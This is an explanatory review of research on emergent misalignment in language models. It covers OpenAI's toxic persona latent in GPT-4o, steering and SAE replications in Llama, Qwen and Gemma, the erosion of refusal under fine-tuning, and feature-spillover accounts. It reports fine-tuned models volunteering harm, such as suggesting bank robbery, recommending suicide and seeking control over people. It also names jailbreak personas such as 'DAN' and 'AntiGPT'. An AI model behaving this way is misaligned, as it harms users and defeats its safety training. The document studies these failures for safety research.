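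The same sum explains why Betley and colleagues' educational models looked aligned on the standard questions. When the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both the careful programmer and the saboteur are likely to supply it. The answer is no longer evidence for either character, so the weights on the two characters don't change.

A model could also fit the data by learning to behave badly on one subject only. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared representations of general and narrow misalignment. The general one achieved a lower loss, meaning it made the training answers more probable. It was also more robust to perturbations and had more influence on the model's behaviour on the kind of text used in pretraining. One would expect these results if the model already had a generally bad character available, but not one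 that only gives bad medical advice.

### How OpenAI found the toxic persona latent

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly incorrect and obviously incorrect answers. Fine-tuning on any of the incorrect sets, but not the correct ones, produced broad misalignment. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

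Wang and colleagues used an SAE trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining text, with 64 latents active on each token. They ranked its latents by activation shift on their 44 prompts, averaged over nine harmful fine-tunes. Eight of these were trained on obviously incorrect advice and one on insecure code. A latent's number is its place in this ranking.

They then narrowed the list in two rounds of steering. In the first, they added each of the top 1,000 latents to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. In the second, they tested the 40 latents that had caused the most misalignment at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and they kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment under this limit.

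Latent 10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, had the largest effect. In pretraining text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a German pilot overheard in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowded market square and a schemer in Harry Potter fan fiction. Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or mockery, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews. The last three respond to fiction and first-person narrative.

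Wang and colleagues tested whether latent 10 represents a character or only harmful subject matter. They used 15,000 ordinary instructions and 15,000 jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its rules. Some of the jailbreaks tell the model to play a lawless character. Others use different tricks, such as presenting a dangerous request as historical research. The latent's peak activation distinguished the role-playing jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It distinguished them from the other jailbreaks nearly as well, at 0.93. Since the other jailbreaks also seek forbidden content, the latent seems to respond more to who is speaking than to what the text is about.

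### What steering and the training loss show

With latent 10 added, the original GPT-4o answers like a comically evil character. For example, when offered one wish, it asks for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Subtracting the latent from the harmful fine-tunes makes them less misaligned. According to OpenAI, this removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not the misalignment caused by bad legal advice. Wang and colleagues picked the ten latents mainly for their effect on the original model, so subtraction is the more independent test, and it shows that the fine-tunes depend at least partly on the latent's direction.

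The ten latents don't all cause the same kind of harm. The toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but does not make it less accurate, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire can also cause factual errors. Different training sets increase the activation of different combinations of the ten. The view therefore doesn't depend on a single "evil" feature, and its supporters usually describe a small set of harmful personas.

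Latent 10's activation also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. For the best latents, the average activation on a single evaluation prompt was enough to tell the two groups apart accurately. This is strong evidence that the shift is consistent across training domains, but weaker evidence that latent 10 would work as a general-purpose detector, because Wang and colleagues used some of the same models to choose it.

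A ranking based on the 44 prompts known to elicit misalignment might favour latents for villainy. To check, the researchers repeated the ranking using examples from the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd of 2.1 million. Two of the ten latents, both linked to storytelling, fell out of the top 1,000.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment without fine-tuning, in which Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured its loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. The persona therefore makes bad advice easier to predict, so training on bad advice directly favours strengthening it. The change in loss distinguished bad advice from good with a score of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 on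 averages over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. The experiment doesn't rule out that other changes reduce the loss more and play a larger part in actual training.

### Reinforcement learning and the personas that models name

A model trained by supervised fine-tuning might simply be copying the tone of its training data. The bad answers came from a model that had been told to be wrong, so thousands of them might sound malicious. In reinforcement learning, the model has no ready-made answers to copy and gets only a score for its own.

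Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, and a "helpful-only" version with no safety training, to give inaccurate answers about health, law and car maintenance, or to write insecure code. Misalignment grew in many of these domains, and more so in the helpful-only version. Reinforcement learning gives the model only a score, which carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. The difference between the two versions also fits this view, because reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does from time to time, and a model without safety training probably misbehaves more often. In supervised fine-tuning, where the training data supplies the bad answers, safety training made little difference.

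The original o3-mini, a reasoning model, often mentions its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. After being rewarded for bad answers, it sometimes gave itself another role, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now", a well-known jailbreak character). Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such characters on many more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

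The training rewarded wrong answers and did not supply these names, so the model must have learned the characters earlier. But a chain of thought is text the model writes, and it does not measure the model's features. Wang and colleagues used their SAE on GPT-4o, so they did not show that a toxic persona latent becomes more active in o3-mini when o3-mini calls itself AntiGPT.

### Replications in open-weight models

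Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so they used models with public weights. Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen (2025) trained SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and found persona features similar to OpenAI's. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, by Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, uses these SAEs and adds Google's Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Each model, harmful or benign, was fine-tuned on 5,400 answers about medicine, law or security. Vetter and colleagues took the 200 latents that rose most in each harmful model relative to its benign counterpart. They read a description of each latent and picked those that seemed relevant, such as latents for jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. This left 25 to 39 candidates per model, 126 in total. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when added to aligned models, with at most 10% of answers incoherent.

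| Model | Latent with the strongest effect | Misaligned answers when steered | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |

The Gemma 3 latent resembles OpenAI's toxic persona. It activates on requests that the assistant become "uncensored" or "evil", and steering with it makes the model describe itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans, sometimes with a note that they are hypothetical. The other models' top latents are less obviously tied to a villainous persona. In Gemma 2, a latent for megalomaniacal declarations was about as effective as the one for gender morality. Most of the effective latents relate to the pursuit of power and control.

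Steering compares less well with fine-tuning in the two smaller models. In Qwen, its rate was much lower than fine-tuning's. In Llama, steering slightly exceeded the 23% rate of the medical fine-tune, which the paper uses for its comparison, but the security fine-tune reached 27%, with more incoherent answers. Each rate comes from 240 answers by a model trained once, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

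Vetter and colleagues looked for the steering strength that caused the most coherent misalignment, which may be far from the amount by which fine-tuning raises the latent. The 62% in Gemma 3 therefore doesn't mean that one latent accounts for more than the whole effect of fine-tuning. Steering of this kind shows what a direction can cause, but finding out how much it contributed to the effect of fine-tuning would require moving the latent by exactly as much as fine-tuning does.

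For three of the models, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same pools of 200 strongly shifted latents. The average best rate of coherent misalignment was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the latents they had picked by meaning. A strong shift is therefore not enough to make a latent cause misalignment, and a latent's description helps predict what it causes, even though four out of five of the chosen latents failed.

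Arditi and Chen had already found three of the four effective Llama latents and one of the five in Qwen. The two groups selected latents in different ways, which makes the agreement more convincing. However, they used the same SAEs, so any quirks of those SAEs would affect both sets of results.

Subtracting latents from the harmful fine-tunes also reduced misalignment. The megalomania latent, when subtracted, cut Gemma 2's misalignment rate from 17–28% to below 1% in all three domains. But the latents that best cause misalignment only partly overlap with those that best remove it from a particular fine-tune. Subtracting Gemma 3's jailbreak persona cut the rate from 35% to 5% after medical training, but only from 25% to 16% after legal training. A latent for stories about AI and space colonies caused only 4% misalignment when added, but subtracting it brought the rate below 9% in every domain.

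### Whether the character was there before fine-tuning

If harmful fine-tuning uses an existing character, it should be possible to find that character beforehand and prevent the training from using it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a test of this idea on Qwen 2.5 14B. The original model processed the same answer twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the speaker. Repeating this in four domains gave a small set of directions that the domains largely shared.

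Removing these persona directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

This is better evidence than a correlation between latents and behaviour, because it interferes with the learning itself. Its one serious weakness is that the treated model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Removing the directions may have prevented the model from learning that behaviour at all, leaving nothing to spread to other topics.

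The model had also been through instruction training before the experiment, so the reckless character could have come from that stage and not from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) address this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They transplanted a persona direction from Qwen 2.5 32B into a model that shares only its pretraining with the source, and 2.83% of that model's answers became misaligned. This suggests that pretraining supplies part of the mechanism, though the effect is small. They also found that whether harmful fine-tuning uses the direction depends on the fine-tuning method, so misalignment can evidently arise without relying on a bad character the model already had.

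### Most of the shifts have nothing to do with villains

Vetter and colleagues classified by hand the latents that shifted most, and most seemed unrelated to alignment. For example, some detect particular tokens or the structure of a prompt or conversation. The researchers measured the shifts relative to benign fine-tunes, so training on medical or legal text can't easily explain them.

A defender of the persona view can reply that the number of latents is the wrong measure. A villain in a play also speaks in different rhythms and starts sentences differently, so a change of character would move features for those things too. This is reasonable, but it means that a list of the largest shifts does not by itself reveal a change of character. The researchers had to know which latents they were looking for. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds a further complication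 by reporting that restoring certain weakened latents also re-aligns the models.

The size of a latent's shift also did not predict how much misalignment steering it caused. Gemma 2's latent for sarcastic praise ranked fourth or fifth by size of shift in all three domains, but steering it caused only 10% misalignment. Steering the megalomania latent caused 36%, although it ranked between 74th and 330th. In GPT-4o, nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent, but none of them made the final ten.

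This is less damaging than it sounds. To a first approximation, a latent's contribution to misaligned behaviour is its shift multiplied by the behaviour's sensitivity to that latent:

contribution of latent i ≈ Δ_i × s_i

A small shift in a latent can matter more than a large shift in another if the model's behaviour is more sensitive to it. If a formatting latent rises by 5 with a sensitivity of 0.01, and a persona latent rises by 0.5 with a sensitivity of 2, their contributions are 0.05 and 1. The view can therefore be correct even if shift and effect are uncorrelated across latents. But its supporters need to know both the shift and the sensitivity for each latent, and steering at the strength that does the most damage gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity.

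### Stories about villains don't make a villainous assistant

Vetter and colleagues also tried to trace the features to their origin. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated 23 of the misalignment-causing latents. The models' developers haven't published their pretraining data, so the documents came from an open collection of similar material. The top results included descriptions of dark fictional characters, first-person accounts of coercive relationships, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

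If misalignment comes from raising these latents, fine-tuning on the documents that activate them should cause it. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 documents that most activated one of its latents. The targeted latent rose in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of them it was among the 200 latents that rose most. The models did not become coherently misaligned. For three of the latents, the researchers then cleaned up the documents, keeping their content and tone, and paired each with a suitable question. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

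A third version worked better, in which GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. Training on 1,000 of these synthetic pairs produced misalignment rates of up to about 11%, with at most 10% incoherence. Pairs based on random documents had less effect. Gemma 3, for instance, reached 4.0% misalignment with these and 10.4% with pairs based on the villain documents. The subject matter therefore contributes a good deal to misalignment, but only when it is presented as an assistant's answers or in a language model's phrasing.

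Wang and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on flawed human work, including real code with security holes and wrong solutions to maths problems. These models gave misaligned answers mainly when they were also becoming incoherent, and the toxic persona latent was not very active.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. A story about a tyrant is evidence that tyrants exist in stories, not that the assistant is one. Synthetic answers sound like the assistant, so they are much stronger evidence about its character. The same reasoning applies to the flawed human work, because people who write buggy code are usually careless or tired rather than malicious.

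The explanation is plausible, but in the cleaned-up version the villain's words did appear in the assistant's turn, as the answer to a question, so supporters must also assume that the model doesn't treat such text as the assistant speaking. A simpler explanation is that human writing differs so much from the model's own style that training on it damages the model before it can learn anything about character. Wang and colleagues found some support for this. Both incoherence and misalignment fell when GPT-4o made minimal edits to the human-written answers. Training on human-written answers in the voice of a helpful but malicious assistant would help to decide between the two explanations.

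A rise in a harmful latent does not always make a model misaligned. The rise may have to be large enough, or to occur when the assistant is speaking.

Researchers could also use this view to explain any result after the fact, by choosing a suitable character for each dataset. Wang and colleagues' loss experiment reduces this risk somewhat, because it lets researchers make a prediction before training. If adding the toxic persona to the original model makes a dataset easier for it to predict, fine-tuning on that dataset should cause misalignment.

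### A change of character, or a blurring of characters

The insecure and educational code datasets of Betley and colleagues provide another test of this view, since only the insecure one should make the assistant look malicious. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports mixed results from Qwen 2.5 14B. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers about 7% more strongly than the first step on educational code did. But after 375 steps, the insecure models gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational models 4.5–8.0%. This is the opposite of what the view predicts, though the rates may be too low to settle much.

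*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) presents a more general challenge. For each evaluation question, the researchers measured how far its representation in the original model lay from the centre of the training data. Questions closer to the centre drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. An assistant that had simply taken on a villainous persona should give evil answers on any topic. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona. A defender of the persona explanation could answer that a model may switch personas according to context, as Dubiński and colleagues' conditionally misaligned models seem to do. In that case, the persona would affect some topics more than others, and distance from the training data would partly explain the model's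 behaviour.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora. The original GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 19% of the time, compared with 48% for a version trained on secure code and 73% for a version trained on insecure code. The insecure-code version's answers also varied more when the same character was asked the same question again.

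They found a related change inside Qwen3-235B. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupied. In the last layer, this number was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a drop about seven percentage points larger than the secure-code model's. Shifting every character equally towards villainy can't explain the drop, because it would leave the number unchanged. However, the insecure-code and secure-code models differed by only half a percentage point when averaged over all 94 layers, and each model came from a single training run.

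The questionnaire results also fit poorly with the view that fine-tuning selects a villainous character. When the original models play toxic characters, they rate care and fairness low. Most of the insecure-code models, answering as themselves, still rate both highly, along with nearly everything else. Costa and Vicente therefore suggest that a rise in OpenAI's toxic persona latent could mean either that fine-tuning has selected a dark character or that the model fails to maintain coherent characters.

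Fine-tuning can strengthen a bad character and blur the differences between characters at the same time. Costa and Vicente propose a way to separate the two effects. Researchers could fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers for each character. If the assistant still became broadly harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, strengthening a bad character would be enough to cause the broad harmfulness without any blurring.

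## The view that fine-tuning weakens the features behind aligned behaviour

Some researchers think harmful fine-tuning mainly takes something away from the model, rather than adding to it by strengthening a bad character. On their view, it weakens what alignment training added when it turned the base model into a helpful assistant, and the base model's older tendencies return.

If this view is right, a model fine-tuned into harmful behaviour should become more like its base model. The most important changes should be decreases, such as the fall in refusal and assistant-identity latents that *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports. Harmful data should also affect a model less if it never had alignment training, because it should have few features behind aligned behaviour to weaken.

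### Does the harmful fine-tune return to the base model?

The fullest statement of this view is *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, by Jeremiah Giordani. Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model, with the instruct version (trained to follow instructions and behave well) and a copy of the instruct version fine-tuned on insecure code.

The first comparison rests on a single question and answer. The user offers the assistant a wish, and the assistant wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model gave this answer a much lower probability than the base and insecure-code models, whose probabilities were very similar. After "I wish I could", the instruct model favoured words such as "help". The other two models' predictions were less certain, and their likely next words included "control" and "erase".

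Giordani then measured the probability of whole answers in nine datasets, four harmless and five harmful, with 400 examples from each. The table gives the average log probability for four of the datasets. Values closer to zero mean higher probability.

| Answers | Instruct model | Insecure-code model | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | −123.9 | −81.9 | −95.3 |
| True answers to factual questions (TruthfulQA) | −77.5 | −33.9 | −43.1 |
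| Compliance with harmful requests (Toxic) | −235.3 | −164.7 | −171.2 |
| Enthusiastic help with abuse (Toxic QA) | −711.7 | −635.6 | −626.8 |

The insecure-code model is closer to the base model than to the instruct model on harmless answers as well as harmful ones, and Giordani acknowledges that the two kinds of dataset show no significant difference. The instruct model probably favours its own phrasing so strongly that it assigns low probability to any other text, even a plain statement of where Barack Obama was born. Fine-tuning on other text would weaken that preference whether or not it made the model harmful. Comparing harmful answers with refusals of the same requests would be a better test of lost alignment.

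The same experiment also measured entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token. By this measure, the insecure-code model was still closer to the instruct model than to the base model. It had moved 25–44% of the way from the instruct model back to the base model, depending on the dataset.

### Opposed gradients for the same code

Giordani also examined how training would change the weights. The gradient of a training example is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Giordani computed gradients for only the output weights of the instruct model's last attention layer, using 400 insecure-code examples and 400 educational examples with the same vulnerable code.

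Gradients from the same dataset were often similar, while gradients from different datasets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani concludes that the model responds to the intent behind the request as well as to the code, and that training on the insecure examples counteracts its alignment.

However, Giordani subtracted an average before displaying the similarities. This removes what the gradients have in common and leaves their differences, so nearly identical gradients can look opposed. Suppose two examples have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so they push the weights in almost the same direction. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

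*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* suggests that training on insecure code and training on educational code have much in common. In a comparison of first training steps in Qwen 2.5 14B, their pushes towards misaligned answers had a correlation of 0.99 across 75 groups of test prompts. A first step on harmless chat pushed slightly harder than a step on insecure code did. The framing of the code therefore makes a consistent but small difference, at least in this model and at the start of training.

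Giordani describes the gradient results as only suggestive, because other differences between the datasets could have produced them. For example, the educational prompts include a note that the vulnerabilities are intentional.

### The layer-by-layer projection

Giordani considers a comparison of activations to be the strongest evidence. At each layer l, he averaged the activations of the instruct and base models over the first 64 tokens of the insecure-code answers, keeping the token positions separate, and took the difference:

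v_l = mean activation of the instruct model − mean activation of the base model

This "alignment direction" is meant to capture what alignment training changed. Giordani projected all three models' activations onto it. The insecure-code model stayed close to the instruct model in the early layers, but moved towards the base model from about layer 30.

A projection can show a return toward the base model even when the fine-tuned model has moved further from it overall. Suppose the base model's activation is (0, 0), the instruct model's is (10, 0), the fine-tuned model's is (7, 20), and the alignment direction is the first axis. The projection has fallen from 10 to 7, which looks like a 30% return. But the distance from the base model has grown from 10 to about 21, because most of the change is along the second axis, which the projection doesn't measure.

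The direction also contains everything else that instruction training changed, including tone and formatting. When Giordani computed it from harmless code or factual questions, the insecure-code model drifted towards the base model in much the same way. Giordani replies that alignment features should be active on all text, so the view predicts a general loss. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if fine-tuning had only weakened the instruct model's style. A model fine-tuned on secure code would help to separate the two explanations, but Giordani did not include one.

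To explain how fine-tuning on insecure code could also harm a model's behaviour in conversation, Giordani looked for the main directions in which the instruct and base models differ at the last layer, separately for insecure code and harmful chat. The second most important direction for code was very similar to the most important one for chat. If the model relies on one direction to avoid both kinds of harm, weakening it by fine-tuning on insecure code would also affect chat.

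As further support, Giordani reports that the same code direction is opposed to a main direction for refusals. This support is weaker than it seems, because the method used, singular value decomposition, does not determine the sign of a direction. It could equally well have returned the reverse of the refusal direction, which would have looked similar to the code direction. The result suggests that harmful answers and refusals vary along a common line, but not that they lie at opposite ends of it.

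### The assistant latents that fall

Much better evidence that something is lost comes from a December 2025 follow-up to the GPT-4o experiments by OpenAI researcher Tom Dupré la Tour. The earlier work had examined the latents whose activation rose most after training on bad advice, including the toxic persona latent. Dupré la Tour took the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most and added each one back to the misaligned models, at the fixed strength used in the earlier work's first round of steering.

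Several of these latents made the models behave well again. Of the ten most effective, two respond to answers in question-and-answer text and five to explanations or advice, such as planning advice and supportive tips from peers. The other three respond to sad news, official announcements and formal documents. None is described as a latent for refusal or for rules about harm.

The latent that fell most also restored good behaviour best. Adding it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models, whereas each of the other effective latents increased incoherence. On web pages, it is most active on instructional text that sounds like ChatGPT. In conversations, it is the most active of all 2.1 million latents on the token that marks the start of the assistant's reply. Strengthening it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it makes them whimsical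 and abstract. Dupré la Tour therefore calls it the assistant persona latent.

He also subtracted these latents from the original GPT-4o, which should make it misaligned if losing them causes misalignment. For many of the best ones, this had only a limited effect. By contrast, adding the toxic persona latent or others like it makes the original model misaligned, and subtracting them from a misaligned model reduces its misalignment. Dupré la Tour concludes that the misaligned persona latents drive misalignment, while the assistant latents protect against it.

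A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose a model's tendency to misbehave is

tendency = max(0, drive − protection)

where the drive comes from harmful features and the protection from assistant features. The following numbers are invented.

| Model | Drive | Protection | Tendency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Original, assistant features removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, harmful features added | 5 | 3 | 2 |
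| Harmful fine-tune | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful fine-tune, assistant features restored | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Removing the protection from the original model has no effect, because there is no drive for it to hold back. In the harmful fine-tune, both changes are necessary, because a drive of 3 would have had no effect if the protection had stayed at 3. The asymmetry is therefore evidence against the idea that erosion alone causes misalignment, but erosion could still be a necessary part of the cause.

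The restoration experiment also has a weakness, because a strong push towards the assistant persona might suppress misalignment even if losing these latents didn't cause it. Restoring each latent only to its original level would better test how much the loss matters.

A defender of the erosion view can also question the reverse test. Dupré la Tour subtracted one latent at a time, but harmful fine-tuning lowers many at once. If several assistant latents do the same job, the original model could lose any one of them and still behave well. Subtracting the whole group would be a fairer test.

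### How harmful prompts move away from the refusal region

Refusal is the part of alignment that researchers can measure most directly. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked what happens to it inside Llama 3.1 8B during fine-tuning. They first identified a few perpendicular directions in the original model's activations that control refusal. Weighted sums of these directions, with no negative weights, form a "refusal cone". They then measured how far the activations on harmful prompts lie along these directions. If B is the matrix with the directions as its columns, the two main measures are

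magnitude = ‖Bᵀh‖  and  alignment = ‖Bᵀh‖ / ‖h‖

The paper defines alignment as the cosine between an activation and its projection onto the refusal directions. Asif and Amiri also found a new set of refusal directions in the fine-tuned model and measured how far it had rotated from the original set. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with.

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After standard fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with RefusalGuard |
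|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the refusal directions | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Magnitude, relative to the original | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Drift of the refusal directions | 0 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attack success | 7% | 41% | 12% |

The changes grew steadily over training and were largest in the middle of the network. Drift was 0.31 at layer 16, compared with 0.21 at layer 8 and 0.22 at layer 24. In the original model, the four refusal directions were about equally active on harmful prompts, but after fine-tuning the first was twice as active as the second. Asif and Amiri suggest that refusal becomes brittle because it depends on fewer directions.

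The first two rows of the table are largely the same finding. Alignment is the magnitude divided by the activation's total length, so if the length barely changes, both must fall by about the same proportion, and they fell by 31% and 32%. The starting alignment of 0.91 is also surprisingly high. Four directions out of thousands account for 83% of an activation's squared length, so they probably capture more than refusal. Measuring harmless prompts in the same way would show how much more they capture.

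Because of the drift, it is also unclear whether the refusal features became weaker or only moved. A drift of 0.31 means that the average cosine between the old and new directions is 0.69, an angle of about 46 degrees. If every refusal direction turned by that angle and kept its full strength, the magnitude measured along the old directions would fall to 0.69. The measured value was 0.68, so rotation alone could explain almost the whole fall. The model clearly refuses less, but this might be because the later layers don't respond to a refusal signal that has moved. Measuring the magnitude along the new directions would help determine whether the features weakened.

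RefusalGuard itself is a training method that penalises changes along the original refusal directions:

total loss = task loss + λ · (average squared change along the refusal directions)

It provides some causal evidence. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples, Llama complied with 69–75% of the harmful prompts in three test sets. With RefusalGuard, it complied with 2% or fewer. Protecting these directions evidently protects refusal, although the penalty may also stop the model from learning the harmful examples. RefusalGuard also reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 76% to 67%.

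Harmless training also weakened refusal. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning on school mathematics, Llama complied with 34–39% of the harmful prompts, and fine-tuning on medical exam questions or general instructions had similar effects. These tests measure whether a model helps a user who asks for something harmful, whereas in emergent misalignment the model volunteers harm without being asked. Betley and colleagues' jailbroken models, for instance, did not become broadly malicious. Weaker refusal can therefore explain why a model complies with more harmful requests, but it does not by itself explain why a model becomes malicious.

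### Models that never learned to refuse

The main objection to this view is based on models that were never trained to refuse. Wang and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request after filtering refusals and safety-related requests out of its training data. If misalignment were simply what remains without safety training, this model should have been broadly misaligned from the start.

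The model did not show general malice across the test questions. Its misalignment score was 7%, and the bad answers, though serious failures, fell into a few narrow categories. About half recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. Most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

A helpful-only model, which had no refusal training to lose, also became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice, about as severely as the safety-trained GPT-4o. Loss of refusal training therefore can't be the main cause in the helpful-only model, and the similar result in GPT-4o suggests that it isn't the main cause there either.

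After training on harmless human-written text or reward hacking, the model's score rose only in areas where it already misbehaved. This seems to fit the erosion view, in which training weakens the remaining restraints and existing misbehaviour becomes more frequent. Training on bad advice instead produced new kinds of misbehaviour, in nearly the same pattern as in the safety-trained model. Fine-tuning may therefore cause both erosion and emergent misalignment, by different routes.

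The reinforcement learning results are even harder to reconcile with a simple version of the view. The helpful-only o3-mini became more misaligned than the ordinary version, although it had less safety training to lose and both started with a misalignment score of 0%. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only version still refused some requests. The result does fit the idea that safety features protect a model, since a model with more protection should be harder to corrupt. But if that is their role, the features that push the model towards harm must come from somewhere else.

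### What a helpful-only model could still lose

A defender of the erosion view can reasonably reply that alignment involves more than refusal. A helpful-only model has still learned to answer questions clearly and give useful advice in an assistant's voice. Dupré la Tour's most effective latents concern these behaviours, so harmful fine-tuning could weaken them even in a model that never learned to refuse. However, his post does not report whether the assistant persona latent's activation falls in the helpful-only models. If it falls as much there as in the safety-trained models, the objection to the erosion view is much weaker.

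Emergent misalignment in base models is harder to explain this way, since they have had no assistant training. A defender of this view would have to say that pretraining already produces a feature representing something like a helpful adviser. There is some support for this. OpenAI trained its SAE on the base version of GPT-4o, and the assistant persona latent responds to instructional web pages, so the base model probably represented this feature before it became an assistant. Alignment training may have mainly made the feature active whenever the assistant speaks.

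But this reply brings the view much closer to the persona explanation. In a mixture of characters, giving more weight to a saboteur necessarily gives less to the helpful adviser, so the rise and the fall would be a single change. Dupré la Tour speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one, and suggests testing this with personas that are not misaligned.

Fine-tuning might also weaken a model's ability to keep any character consistent, not only the assistant. Costa and Vicente gave models role-playing questionnaires and measured consistency as the inverse of the spread between repeated answers. After training on insecure code, consistency fell by 75% on average across four families of models, although the models showed no detectable loss of general knowledge. Consistency also fell by 60% in the models trained on secure code, so most of the loss seems to come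 from the fine-tuning itself, and only the remaining 15 percentage points can be attributed to the insecure code.

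## The view that harmful features rise because they overlap with the trained ones

On a third view, fine-tuning strengthens the features that help the model predict its training data, and harmful features rise as a side effect because their directions overlap with those features. Unlike the persona view, this view doesn't require the harmful features themselves to help with prediction. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument for it.

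### How a push along one direction reaches its neighbours

The argument takes three lines. The first is the usual assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, here all of length 1. The second describes fine-tuning. Training on insecure code favours a stronger insecure-code feature, so Minegishi and colleagues approximate the change in the activation as a push of size s along that feature's direction:

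Δh ≈ s φ_insecure

This treats fine-tuning as if it were steering. (The paper equates Δh with the gradient of the loss, although training moves against the gradient. The difference doesn't matter here, because s can have either sign.)

The third line gives the change in the reading of any other feature j. If the SAE reads each feature along the same direction that it uses to rebuild it, the reading changes by the projection of the push onto φ_j:

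Δα_j = φ_j · Δh ≈ s (φ_j · φ_insecure) = s cos θ

Here θ is the angle between a feature's direction and the direction of the insecure-code feature. A feature at right angles to the insecure-code feature doesn't change, and one at a smaller angle rises in proportion to cos θ. The paper calls this effect gradient spillover.

In Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model in the study, the average cosine similarity to toxic features is 0.209 for insecure-code features and 0.047 for secure-code features. Moving an activation 10 units along an insecure-code direction therefore raises its component along a toxic direction by 2.09 on average, compared with 0.47 for a secure-code direction. If both kinds of training move activations equally far, training on insecure code strengthens toxic features about 4.4 times as much as training on secure code.

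### How the features were matched to the data

To find the latents for insecure code, Minegishi and colleagues followed each code sample with a request to classify it as insecure or secure, and recorded the SAE latent activations at the last token. They kept the 100 latents whose activation correlated most strongly with the label "insecure". They found latents for secure code and for correct and incorrect advice in the same way. For toxic latents, they compared text with a toxicity score of at least 0.9 to text that scored at most 0.1.

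They then found the most similar toxic latent for each latent in a group and averaged these cosine similarities. So 0.209 is the average similarity to the nearest of 100 toxic latents, and the spillover into a typical toxic latent would be smaller.

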